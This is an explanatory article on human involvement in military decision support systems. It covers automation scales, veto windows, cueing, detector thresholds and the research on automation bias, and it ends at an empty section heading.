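# Cueing, Recommendations and Limited Time to Veto in Military Decision Support

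## From advice to automatic action: the levels of human involvement

Military decision support systems are computer programs that gather or analyse information and offer targets, options or actions to a person who decides. Armed forces use them for air and missile defence, for planning air strikes and for running drones. Some only mark a point on a screen. Others prepare a complete attack and launch it unless somebody stops them in time. Engineers describe this range with levels of automation, a scale that runs from a person doing everything to a machine deciding and acting alone. Between the two ends, the person's real share in the decision depends on what they see, what they can still change and what happens if they do nothing.

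In this example, a warship's radar picks up an aircraft that nobody on board has identified. The aircraft is 40 kilometres away and closing at 300 metres a second, so it will reach the ship in a little over two minutes. The radar software keeps a track of it (a running record of position, course and speed), which an operator sees as a symbol on a screen, among perhaps dozens of others. Five kinds of system would each handle this track differently.

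The first gives a cue. The software highlights the track as a possible threat, and the operator still has to identify the aircraft and decide whether to warn it by radio, whether to fire, and which weapon to use. Cueing leaves the choice of action open, but it draws the operator's attention away from the other tracks.

A shortlist goes further. The software drops possible responses that it rates as unsuitable, such as a gun that cannot reach that far, and displays three others: a radio warning, jamming, or a missile. The operator picks one and may never learn which options the software dropped, or why.

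With a recommendation, the display presents one response as the best, such as firing a missile. The operator can follow the advice or do something else, but has to give the orders either way.

Under approval before action, which engineers also call management by consent, the software has already assigned a launcher and calculated when to fire, and the missile launches if the operator presses a key. Agreeing therefore takes one keystroke, while any other response takes as much work as it would with a recommendation.

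The last arrangement is a veto window, also called management by exception. A countdown appears beside the track, and the system launches the missile at zero unless the operator cancels.

### Two scales

The best-known scale of automation comes from a report that had nothing to do with weapons. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, with their mechanical arms and sensors, and asked how the human operator's part changes with the degree of automation. Their ten levels, in the form in which later authors usually restate them, come to this:

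1. The person makes every decision and takes every action unaided.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer cuts the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and reports only if the person asks.
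9. The computer acts, and reports only if its own program calls for a report.
10. The computer decides and acts without reference to the person at all.

The top four levels differ only in what the person learns after the system has acted. This information matters a good deal to someone steering an undersea vehicle through a long task, because they can correct one move with the next. It matters less once a missile is in the air, although an operator who learns of the first shot may still prevent another.

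Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, cut the scale to five levels and rewrote it around targets. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of academics, and wrote the guidelines for diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations. At level 1 a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At level 2 a program supplies a list of targets and a person chooses among them. At level 3 the program selects a target and a person must approve. At level 4 the program selects and the person has a restricted time to veto, and at level 5 the program selects and attacks with nobody involved. (Sharkey regards level 1 as the ideal, level 2 as acceptable under conditions, and the other three as unacceptable.)

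The two scales line up as follows.

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | Sheridan and Verplank | Sharkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | No attack | 1 | 1 |
| Cue | No attack | No level of its own | 1, or 2 if the system marks several targets |
| Shortlist | No attack | 3 | 2 |
| Recommendation | No attack | 4 | No level of its own |
| Approval before action | No attack | 5 | 3 |
| Veto window | Attack goes ahead | 6 | 4 |
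| Machine alone | Attack goes ahead | 7 to 10 | 5 |

The gaps arise because Sheridan and Verplank's levels are about options for action, while Sharkey's are about targets. A system that only points things out therefore has no obvious place on the first scale, and a list of three ways to deal with one aircraft does not fit well on the second. A recommendation falls between Sharkey's second and third levels, as does a ranked list of targets, because its top entry works much like a recommendation.

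### What silence does

At every level of either scale up to and including approval before action, the ship does not fire if the operator does nothing. The next step up is the only one that changes this default, because the ship then fires unless the operator vetoes it.

An operator may not respond because they agree with the machine's recommendation, are busy with another track, are unsure, are waiting for a superior to answer, or are looking at a frozen display. In all of these cases, an approval system holds fire, while a veto system launches. The veto system's log then looks the same whether the operator agreed or never saw the countdown.

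Simple arithmetic gives the size of the change. Let *r* be the probability that the operator reaches a decision and enters it before time runs out. Let *e* be the probability that this decision is to fire when the aircraft is harmless. Under approval, the ship fires on a harmless aircraft with probability *r* × *e*. Under a veto, it also fires whenever no decision arrives, for a total probability of *r* × *e* + (1 − *r*). Suppose for illustration that operators decide in time in 80% of cases and that 10% of their decisions about harmless aircraft are wrong. The approval system then fires on 8% of harmless aircraft and the veto system on 28%. If the aircraft is instead a real attacker, and operators who decide in time wrongly hold fire 10% of the time, the approval system fires on 72% of attackers and the veto system on 92%.

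In both cases the gap is 1 − *r*, or 20 percentage points. The two arrangements give different results only when the operator doesn't decide in time and the default takes effect. This happens more often when time is short, which is also the usual argument for having a veto window.

The sum assumes that people judge equally well under both arrangements, and they may not. Sharkey expects a short countdown to make judgement worse, because hurried people settle on the first plausible reading and stop looking for evidence against it. Sharkey also argues that letting an attack go ahead unless someone intervenes undermines presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians. The argument for allowing only a veto is that some attacks arrive too fast and in too great a number for people to approve each shot. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles may well prefer launching by mistake to failing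 to launch, but ought to prefer the opposite when airliners are nearby. Neither default is safer in general, and a designer who picks one is judging, knowingly or not, which mistake is worse.

### One system, several levels

The 1978 scale starts with options for action, so the cue had no proper place on it. The scale also leaves out the work that software does on that ship before anyone faces a choice. The software filters the radar echoes, joins successive echoes into a track and estimates what kind of object the track represents.

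Sheridan returned to the problem two decades later with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), they observed that the ten levels mainly describe how a system decides and acts. They divided the task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can have a different level of automation, from low to high.

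On the ship, the first stage is almost wholly automatic in all five arrangements, since nobody reads raw echoes. The second is highly automatic once the software labels the track "probably hostile". The arrangements differ at the third stage, and at the fourth in who starts the launch. A cueing system is therefore highly automated in gathering and analysing information and hardly automated in acting. Calling it "low automation" because a person picks the response would ignore most of what the machine does. If the label is wrong, the operator is still free to choose a response but bases that choice on false information.

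The stages also show why the amount of automation is a poor guide to how well people perform. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a laboratory experiment on a fast-changing control task, with no lives at stake. Performance was significantly worse when people and software generated options together than when either did so alone. On a simple ladder of automation levels, the shared arrangement lies between the other two, so one would expect its results to fall between theirs. When the software took over the choice among options, participants had a lighter workload and a better grasp of the situation, but performance barely improved.

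Some specialists would drop the levels altogether. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such scales predict much and dispute that they help in designing or operating highly automated systems. Their objection applies most strongly to using the levels as a design tool. The scale can still describe what a system does when its operator does not respond, because that description requires no prediction about performance.

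### In, on and out of the loop

Diplomats and officers seldom use the ten levels. They talk about whether a person is in, on or out of the loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines these terms clearly. With a person in the loop, the machine does part of the task, then stops until the person takes a positive step. With a person on the loop, the machine keeps going unless the person intervenes to halt it. With the person out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

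Four of the five ways of handling the radar track, from the cue to the approval key, put the operator in the loop, while the fifth, the veto window, puts the operator on the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" therefore covers both a commander who has weighed an attack for an hour and an operator who presses a key when a box turns red. Someone who hears a weapon described this way learns little beyond what happens if the operator does nothing.

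CNAS cautioned that the relationship between person and machine is only one of three dimensions of autonomy. The second is the machine's intelligence, which is independent of the first, because a system can be very intelligent and still wait for a human answer, or very simple and act alone. The third, which CNAS called the most important, is the task. A toaster and a landmine are both simple automatic devices, but only the landmine's task raises concern. It therefore makes more sense to ask of each task whether a person does it, supervises it or cannot affect it. After launching a homing missile, for example, the crew may have no way to call it back, which puts them out of the loop for steering. They were still in the loop for the choice of target, because they launched the missile at a particular one.

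### The American definitions

US policy sorts weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one whose designers intend it to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects targets itself but lets operators step in and end an engagement. The directive treats this last class as a kind of autonomous weapon, though people often think of it as halfway between the other two.

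The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to operators, prioritise targets already selected, time the shot, and home in at the end. The operator must keep control over the decision to select targets. A weapon can therefore be close to fully automatic in three of Parasuraman's four stages and still count as semi-autonomous.

Semi-autonomous weapons are permitted to time the shot, so they can have the same veto window as autonomous ones. Suppose the software counts down to the best moment and fires at the unknown aircraft unless someone cancels. The weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator had already selected the aircraft as a target, but autonomous under an operator's supervision if the software selected it, even though the screen could look identical in both cases.

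The department's definition of operator supervision also does not require a veto before the first shot. Operators must be able to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the definition does not specify a time limit. A gun that opens fire at once and stops when the operator hits a switch could meet this definition, though it is closer to level 7 than to level 6 on the 1978 scale.

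"Select" is ambiguous here too. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. When software nominates a target and a person presses "approve", the program is the one selecting under Sharkey's scale, while American usage tends to treat the operator as the one selecting. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article on the directive, discusses the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly run a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on whether to engage each target the drone finds. On that account, the article concludes, forces run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous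 one. A weapon's class depends on how people choose to use it as well as on what it can do. The department reviews a weapon that has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as an autonomous one.

The term "specific target group" is also imprecise. The department's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, and it rules out a general class, such as every tank of one model. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The definition does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it may, the machine is doing a fair part of the target selection.

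The directive covers only weapon systems and explicitly excludes other autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. On a plain reading, a program that draws up target lists at a headquarters and is not connected to a launcher belongs to none of the three classes, however much it shapes the attack. According to Just Security, it is similarly unclear where software agents that propose courses of action to commanders would fall.

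The directive sorts systems into the three classes but prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, as an article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, stressed. Its wording has been fairly stable. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department kept its 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon and dropped only the word "human" before "operator", which changes little, since the glossary still defines an operator as a person. A larger revision may be due. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House told the Secretary of War, as the Secretary of Defense is now titled, to update the directive within 90 days of early June. It is unclear whether the new text has come out, and it could change any of these distinctions.

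### Two meanings of "out of the loop"

Arguments about "man out of the loop" weapons often go wrong because the phrase has two meanings. The first is that the person has no means to intervene, for example because the console has no cancel key or the radio link to the weapon is lost. The CNAS definitions use this meaning, and an inspector can check for it by looking at the equipment.

In the second case, the person has the means to intervene but no real influence. The ship's cancel key works, but the operator has ten seconds, sees only the software's label for the track, and has no other source to check it against. They would let the launch go ahead whether the aircraft was a bomber or an airliner. Detecting this problem requires trials in which the software is sometimes wrong, to see whether the operator's answer changes, because inspecting the equipment will not reveal it.

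People can drift into the second condition just by watching. The US Federal Aviation Administration warns designers in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, that operators cannot stay aware of a system's state passively. The experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found a related cost. Participants gained most when the machine carried out the actions, but only while it worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves were worse at recovering.

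Such people lack what psychologists call situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. For the ship's operator, that means noticing that the track is climbing, understanding that a climbing aircraft on a civil air route is probably an airliner, and expecting it to pass overhead.

An operator with poor situation awareness has little basis for judging the machine's output and may wrongly accept or reject it. Automation bias is accepting the output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite such evidence, as when an operator fires because the label reads "hostile" even though the same screen shows the aircraft climbing. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, perhaps because it was wrong last week. Agreement rates alone cannot reveal either fault, because a crew that accepts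 98 out of 100 recommendations may be deferring blindly or may be using a system that was right 98 times.

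## Cueing: directing the operator's attention to possible targets

A cue influences what the operator looks at but leaves them free to choose any response, including none. Armed forces use cueing where they collect far more imagery than their people can examine. In aided target recognition, a common form of cueing, software marks possible targets in camera or infrared images and a person decides what they are. Project Maven, the best-known American targeting programme, began with this kind of work on drone video.

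### From picture to box

Suppose a drone photographs a region with 10,000 vehicles, and an analyst is looking for mobile missile launchers. A detector (software trained on labelled pictures) scores every vehicle on how closely it resembles a launcher. The software draws a box on the analyst's screen around each vehicle that scores above a threshold someone set beforehand. The analyst opens the boxed pictures one by one, zooms in, perhaps compares them with last week's photographs, and decides which vehicles are launchers.

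A box around a launcher is a hit, and a box around any other vehicle is a false alarm. A launcher without a box is a miss. The hit rate is the share of launchers that get a box, and the false alarm rate is the share of other vehicles that get one.

Suppose 20 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers, and the detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It boxes 19 launchers and about 100 of the 9,980 other vehicles, so only about 16% of the boxes are right. Launchers are so rare that false alarms outnumber them even at this low rate. If 2,000 of the vehicles were launchers, 96% of the same detector's boxes would be right. An analyst can therefore learn very little about how far to trust a box in the field from a trial on a test range where every fifth vehicle is a target.

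Working detectors can be much worse than this one. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern machines that screen cabin baggage for explosives have hit rates of 75% to 90% and false alarm rates of 6% to 20%. Even at 6%, the analyst would face about 600 false boxes.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more launchers and also boxes more lorries. How bad the trade is depends on how well the scores separate the two kinds of vehicle. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, uses the standard measure of this, called sensitivity:

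d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the scores of launchers and of other vehicles follow bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold changes H and F but not d′. The detector in the example has a d′ of about 4, which gives these illustrative results:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Launchers boxed | Launchers missed | Other vehicles boxed | Boxes that are right |
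|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | About 20 | About 0 | About 500 | 4% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 19 | 1 | About 100 | 16% |
| High | 81% | 0.1% | About 16 | About 4 | About 10 | 62% |

Only a better detector or better images would reduce both misses and false alarms. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one launcher. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), designers typically set the threshold low because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms. They don't always realise that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore the machine.

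Even a careful analyst who correctly rejects nine in ten of the false boxes will report about 10 harmless vehicles as launchers at the middle threshold, and about 50 at the low one.

### What cues do for a search

Without help, people search slowly and often miss their target, and cues can improve their performance greatly. In *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024) had US soldiers search simulated infrared scenes for the one person holding a rifle, with 60 seconds per scene, and analysed the results of 29 soldiers. At the longest range, soldiers found the target 71% of the time without cues and 99% of the time with a marker directly above it. With a marker five degrees off, which might be closer to an unarmed person than to the armed one, they still found the target 95% of the time.

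Cues helped most when the search was hardest. In the most crowded scenes at the longest range, unaided soldiers found only 39% of targets and took 49 seconds on average, against 21 seconds with an exact cue. Most failures happened because time ran out, so the cues helped mainly by saving time. But every scene contained a target, and every cue belonged to it, even when the cue was a few degrees off. In the scenes with cues, soldiers never had to dismiss a false cue or look for another target that the system had missed. The figures for cued search are therefore closer to the best that cueing can do than to what a detector in real use would deliver.

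Cues can also use sound or touch. In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi sensory cues* (2013), 60 people searched several screens for targets. Touch and sound cues together made successful searches more than 43% faster, and cut missed targets by 86% and false alarms by more than 77%. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026) suggests a similar benefit for command posts. Its participants, who had military training but were not actual mission commanders, noticed significantly more of the major events in a simulation when sounds accompanied the visual cues.

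A cue that draws attention strongly does so even when it is wrong. Warden, Wickens and Rehberg (2023) compared cues for searchers wearing headsets and found that the most effective cue was also the one people most often followed blindly when it was wrong.

### What cued people overlook

A correct cue can also do harm. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) asked 16 people, half of them from the military, to play army scouts and look for tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain shown on the walls of a room. An arrow pointed towards every tank, half of the mines and none of the soldiers.

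On one trial in ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device, within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The researchers had told participants that reporting the device took precedence over everything else, and had made it stand out more from the background than the other targets. No arrow pointed to the device. Participants found it 72% of the time when it was near a soldier, but only 53% when it was near a cued tank. The arrows were accurate throughout, and they greatly shortened the search for mines without making it less accurate.

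The comparison is imperfect because tanks and soldiers differ in more than whether an arrow pointed to them. Participants could also report only one object in each scene, so anyone who reported the tank first had missed the device. This makes the experiment a poor measure of whether people can see an uncued object, but quite a good model of an analyst who finds the object marked by the box and opens the next picture. An analyst could presumably miss a school bus parked beside a launcher in the same way, although Yeh and colleagues tested only additional targets.

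Professionals can also miss targets when cues are wrong. Huegli and colleagues tested 112 airport security screeners and analysed the results of 99. A simulated explosives detector drew red frames on X-ray images of bags, and the screeners had to look for bombs, guns and knives. In some bags the frame marked a harmless item while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the image. Screeners missed more knives when the detector made errors of this kind, even though the researchers had warned them about these errors.

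The explosives detector was not built to find knives, and this limitation is the part of the result that applies most easily to war. Military detectors, too, can recognise only certain kinds of object. In November 2025 ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* described a US Army exercise in which soldiers had spent a week training software to recognise tanks. An operator using such software still has to look for everything that isn't a tank. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a thesis from Flinders University in Australia, describes this as a double search, one for the targets that the system can identify and another for those that it can't. The boxes help only with the first search, and may draw time and attention away from the second.

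### Following wrong cues and ignoring right ones

Soldiers also use combat identification aids, which help them tell friend from enemy or decide whether anyone is there. The psychologist Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an aid that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Students followed the aid in 27% of the cases where it was wrong (automation bias) and went against it in 13% of the cases where it was right (algorithm aversion). Wrongly following the aid was the more common error at every level of reliability.

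A more recent experiment seems to contradict this. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) gave 127 people a detection task with and without an aid, and compared their accuracy with the best accuracy possible with the aid. People consistently fell short because they used the aid too little. They fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when the aid could have helped them most.

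The two results are compatible because a reliable aid is right much more often than it is wrong. At Dzindolet's average rates, an aid that is right 90% of the time would be wrong on 100 of 1,000 slides, and people would follow it into error on 27 of them. It would be right on the other 900, and people would overrule it on 117. So although people are more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, rejecting right answers causes most of the errors. A person checking the aid's answers can therefore do worse than the aid alone. In one condition of Zhou's experiment, in which the alarms also showed how confident the machine was, students working with a 90% reliable aid had a sensitivity of 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the machine alone, but there were only six students in that group.

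Which fault matters more depends on the weapon and the target. A soldier who wrongly accepts "enemy" may kill a friend. Some aids never give that answer. They send a signal to a transponder and report "friend" if it replies and "unknown" if it doesn't. An unknown person may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has a flat battery. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) found that people made better use of the "unknown" answer when the experimenters told them how reliable it was. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a study of infantry using such a system on a rifle, found that the system's reliability made no significant difference to how many threats the participants missed.

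The kind of error an aid makes also shapes how people use it. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor drones with a collision warning that tended either to miss dangers or to give false alarms. Participants acted on warnings more often when the aid was prone to misses, and were more willing to do nothing in the absence of a warning when it was prone to false alarms. Both habits make sense, because a warning from an aid that seldom gives false alarms is worth heeding, and an aid that warns at the slightest sign is unlikely to miss a real danger. Ratings of trust fell by similar amounts with both aids, so a commander who only asked operators whether they trusted the system would not learn which habit they had formed.

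This was a collision task rather than a search for targets, but the same reasoning applies to the launchers. With a high threshold, most boxes are correct and the analyst is right to take them seriously, but four launchers are among the nearly 10,000 unmarked vehicles.

### The vehicles without a box

If the analyst needs a minute for each vehicle, checking the 119 vehicles boxed at the middle threshold takes about two hours. Checking the other 9,881 would take about 165 hours, or four working weeks, and the detector was meant to avoid that work. The analyst is allowed to check them, but in practice nobody will, so the missed launcher goes unexamined without anyone having decided that it was harmless.

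The analyst is in the loop for every vehicle that the system marks with a box. The threshold determined the outcome for the other vehicles, and whoever set it may have done so months earlier, in an office, with no particular vehicle in mind. The machine has in effect acted alone on those vehicles, although a description of the system would show a person choosing every target.

Misses are also hard to discover afterwards. The analyst sees each false alarm on opening the picture, so a unit soon learns how often its boxes are wrong, but not how many launchers were never boxed. Checking unmarked vehicles at random can reveal misses, but it works slowly when targets are this rare. A sample of 500 would have about a 5% chance of including the one missed launcher. A unit can therefore come to regard a detector as excellent because it sees the false alarms but not the misses.

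Some systems remove the unmarked material from view. In one mode of Zhou's simulated subway checkpoint, the software hid every bag it judged safe, and participants rechecked only those it called dangerous. Thirty of every hundred bags contained a forbidden item. The version with 70% reliability would hide about nine of these, and the students who used it called this mode unacceptable. The 90% version would hide about three, yet its users gave this mode the highest trust ratings of the three they tried. With six people in each group, only one of those differences was statistically significant. Zhou did not compare detection in this mode with the others, because hiding some of the bags changed the decisions participants had to make.

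Military designers have a strong reason to do the same. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, an August 2025 article about plans rather than results, describes putting aided target recognition on small drones that would detect threats automatically and report them to an infantry squad. The aim is to free soldiers from flying the drone so that more of them can keep fighting. A squad in contact with the enemy can hardly spare someone to watch the full video, so its knowledge of the ground beyond its own view will depend largely on what the software reports.

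## Shortlists and recommendations: how narrowing the options shapes the choice

A detector's threshold determines which vehicles an analyst will probably never look at. Software that narrows options has a similar effect at the next step, when people know the target and have to choose how to deal with it.

The US Navy faced this problem with the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. The Navy expected to have up to 128 missiles in the air during a single strike. If a previously hidden enemy air-defence launcher switches on its radar, an operator has to find a missile to send after it, often by diverting one from another target.

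### Filtering, ranking and recommending

Software can first filter out missiles that have too little fuel or the wrong warhead for the job. Both checks have definite answers, and doing them by hand for 128 missiles would overload the operator. But a filter hides errors in its data and rules. If a faulty sensor gives too low a fuel reading, the software drops a missile that could have reached the launcher, and the operator cannot correct that error by choosing well among the rest.

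Unlike filtering, ranking the remaining missiles requires a judgment about what matters most. In this made-up example, three missiles have passed the filter. Each has a score out of ten for how soon it would arrive, and another for how little diverting it would weaken the strike.

| Missile | Early arrival | Little lost by diverting | Total, equal weights | Total, 60% on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
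| A | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

B ranks first with equal weights, but A does if early arrival counts for 60% of the total. An operator who sees only the ranking does not know that the top two are nearly tied, or that their order depends on the weights someone chose. The formula also leaves out anything its designers could not quantify, such as a report that a second launcher will probably appear soon and that a missile should be kept for it.

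A recommendation shows only the top-ranked missile, so it can hide all of these errors, along with a second missile that ranked almost as high. The operator can ask for alternatives but needs some reason to ask.

### The Tomahawk experiment

Before anyone had built the real display, the engineers Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested whether ranking the missiles would help. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* reports that they trained 70 engineering students at the University of Virginia for about an hour and a half and excluded six who failed a quiz. The other 64 each worked through two scenarios, one with a ranking and one without.

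Participants took the test on paper. They heard a briefing, looked at a projected map and received a printed grid with missiles down the side and targets along the top. An empty cell meant the missile could not switch to that target, and a number in brackets gave the time left to redirect it. The sample grid lists only four missiles, far fewer than a real strike might involve. In the ranked version, a circle beside each candidate was shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best, using a formula that combined time to impact, the priorities of missile and target, and how long the missile could circle in the air. Participants marked their choice while a fellow student timed them with a stopwatch.

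Half of them received intelligence that the formula could not take into account, and which made its top choice wrong.

Participants decided significantly faster with the ranking (F(1,62) = 37.1, partial eta squared 0.374). The effect was large, accounting for about 37% of the variation in decision time not explained by other factors. When the ranking was wrong, the conflicting intelligence did not noticeably slow them down. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly with and without the ranking (p = 0.222), but among people using it, significantly more chose the wrong missile when its advice was wrong (p = 0.024).

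This evidence is weaker than it may sound. Cummings and Guerlain gave an effect size for speed but none for accuracy, and cautioned that their test of accuracy does not establish cause and effect. Participants with the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, which may have made their problem harder regardless of what the circles showed. None of the participants was a trained operator, since the job did not yet exist.

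Cummings and Guerlain nevertheless dropped the ranking from the next prototype. The software would still find every missile able to reach the new target, but the operator would choose among them without advice. They reasoned that finding the missiles is a matter of applying rules, while choosing one depends on knowledge that the operator may have and the computer may not. They planned to reconsider once they had watched people use a more realistic version.

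The operator is in the loop in both versions, but if nobody redirects the missile, it continues to the target it already has, and the launcher may get away.

### Missed events and wrong advice

The students in the Tomahawk test had to notice that a briefing contradicted a chart. In an earlier experiment, the contradiction was much plainer. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes the experiment, which she ran with Kathleen Mosier and others. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

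The researchers told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid was silent on six of the 100 events and gave wrong directions on another six.

When the aid gave no prompt, the students who had it missed 41% of the events, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave wrong directions, students followed them 65% of the time, even though the same screen showed instruments they knew to be accurate. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong directions, and only one person followed none.

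An event that the aid does not announce is like an option missing from a targeting display's shortlist, and a wrong direction from the aid is like a bad recommendation. The aided students did not have to search for the evidence, but a strike planner might, so planners would probably find such errors harder to catch.

Still, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events against 84 for those without it, because it helped them on the 88 events where it was right. But a missed gauge and a wrong button press counted equally in this simulator, whereas a wrong missile launch could do far more harm than a late one.

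The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) builds on findings of this sort to argue that a weapon's interface can become a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets operators treat the decision as the machine's. The idea is plausible, but the argument relies heavily on analogies with long-range killing and with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people gave electric shocks more readily to someone they could not see.

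Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs who shared responsibility for watching the instruments, and the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. A parallel NASA study found the same problem in two-person crews of real pilots.

### Describing the situation or naming the action

If recommendations cause the problem, designers could have the software describe the situation and leave the response to the operator. In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested both designs with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice could form on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and nine had a command display that also told them how to respond.

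*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that pilots with either display handled the ice better than unaided pilots when the display was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than unaided pilots, although they could feel from the aircraft's motion that something did not fit. The command display impaired performance more. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that designers should prefer status displays unless an aid is perfectly reliable, which no aid will be in combat. In a 2007 experiment on command-and-control decisions by Ericka Rovira and colleagues, accuracy similarly suffered most when a wrong aid named one best decision.

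But the evidence is mixed. In Manzey and colleagues' own experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. One aid diagnosed faults, a second also listed the repairs, and a third carried out the repairs once the student agreed. Each aid improved performance, and students showed similar levels of automation bias whichever one they had.

One likely reason is that all three aids began with a diagnosis. Someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis will probably choose a wrong repair even without a recommendation, just as a ship's operator who believes the label "hostile" doesn't need a recommendation in order to fire. Leaving out the recommendation protects operators only if the information it would have been based on is sound, or if they check that information. In earlier experiments with the same kind of simulator, between 21% and 75% of participants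 acted on a wrong diagnosis, but few of those who had checked all the relevant readings did.

The Tomahawk designers' compromise seems reasonable in this light, but the risk is now that the software will rule out a missile it shouldn't. Their display partly guards against this by keeping a row on the grid for each missile ruled out, so an operator can at least see that the missile exists and ask why its cell is empty.

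### More work, less time

Real planners may have only minutes to decide. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined how a deadline affects people who can choose whether to use automation. They recruited 18 people, mostly students, to match Tomahawk missiles to missions, and analysed the results of 16. Participants could press a button to get a complete plan from the software. They knew that this plan always met the fixed requirements for warheads and navigation equipment but was usually not the best available.

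In the easier scenario, participants had five minutes. The harder one began the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the mission priorities, and participants had to replan in the remaining 90 seconds.

Time pressure doubled the odds of participants calling on the automation more often (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither the quality of their plans nor the way they worked, measured through recurring sequences of mouse actions, changed significantly. With only 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in either. Plan quality may also have held steady because the extra help from the automation made up for the lost time.

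Some participants said afterwards that they had refused to use an algorithm they knew was imperfect, and the change of orders seemed to cause these people the most difficulty. Several others realised too late that they should have used it, and said they had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The best result in the harder scenario came from someone who called up the software's plan, accepted it as good enough and then improved one pair of assignments.

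That person used the recommendation as a first draft. This worked because the whole plan was on the screen, the fixed requirements were certain to be right, and a better pairing was easy to recognise. Drafts from newer software do not always meet these conditions.

### Software that drafts whole plans

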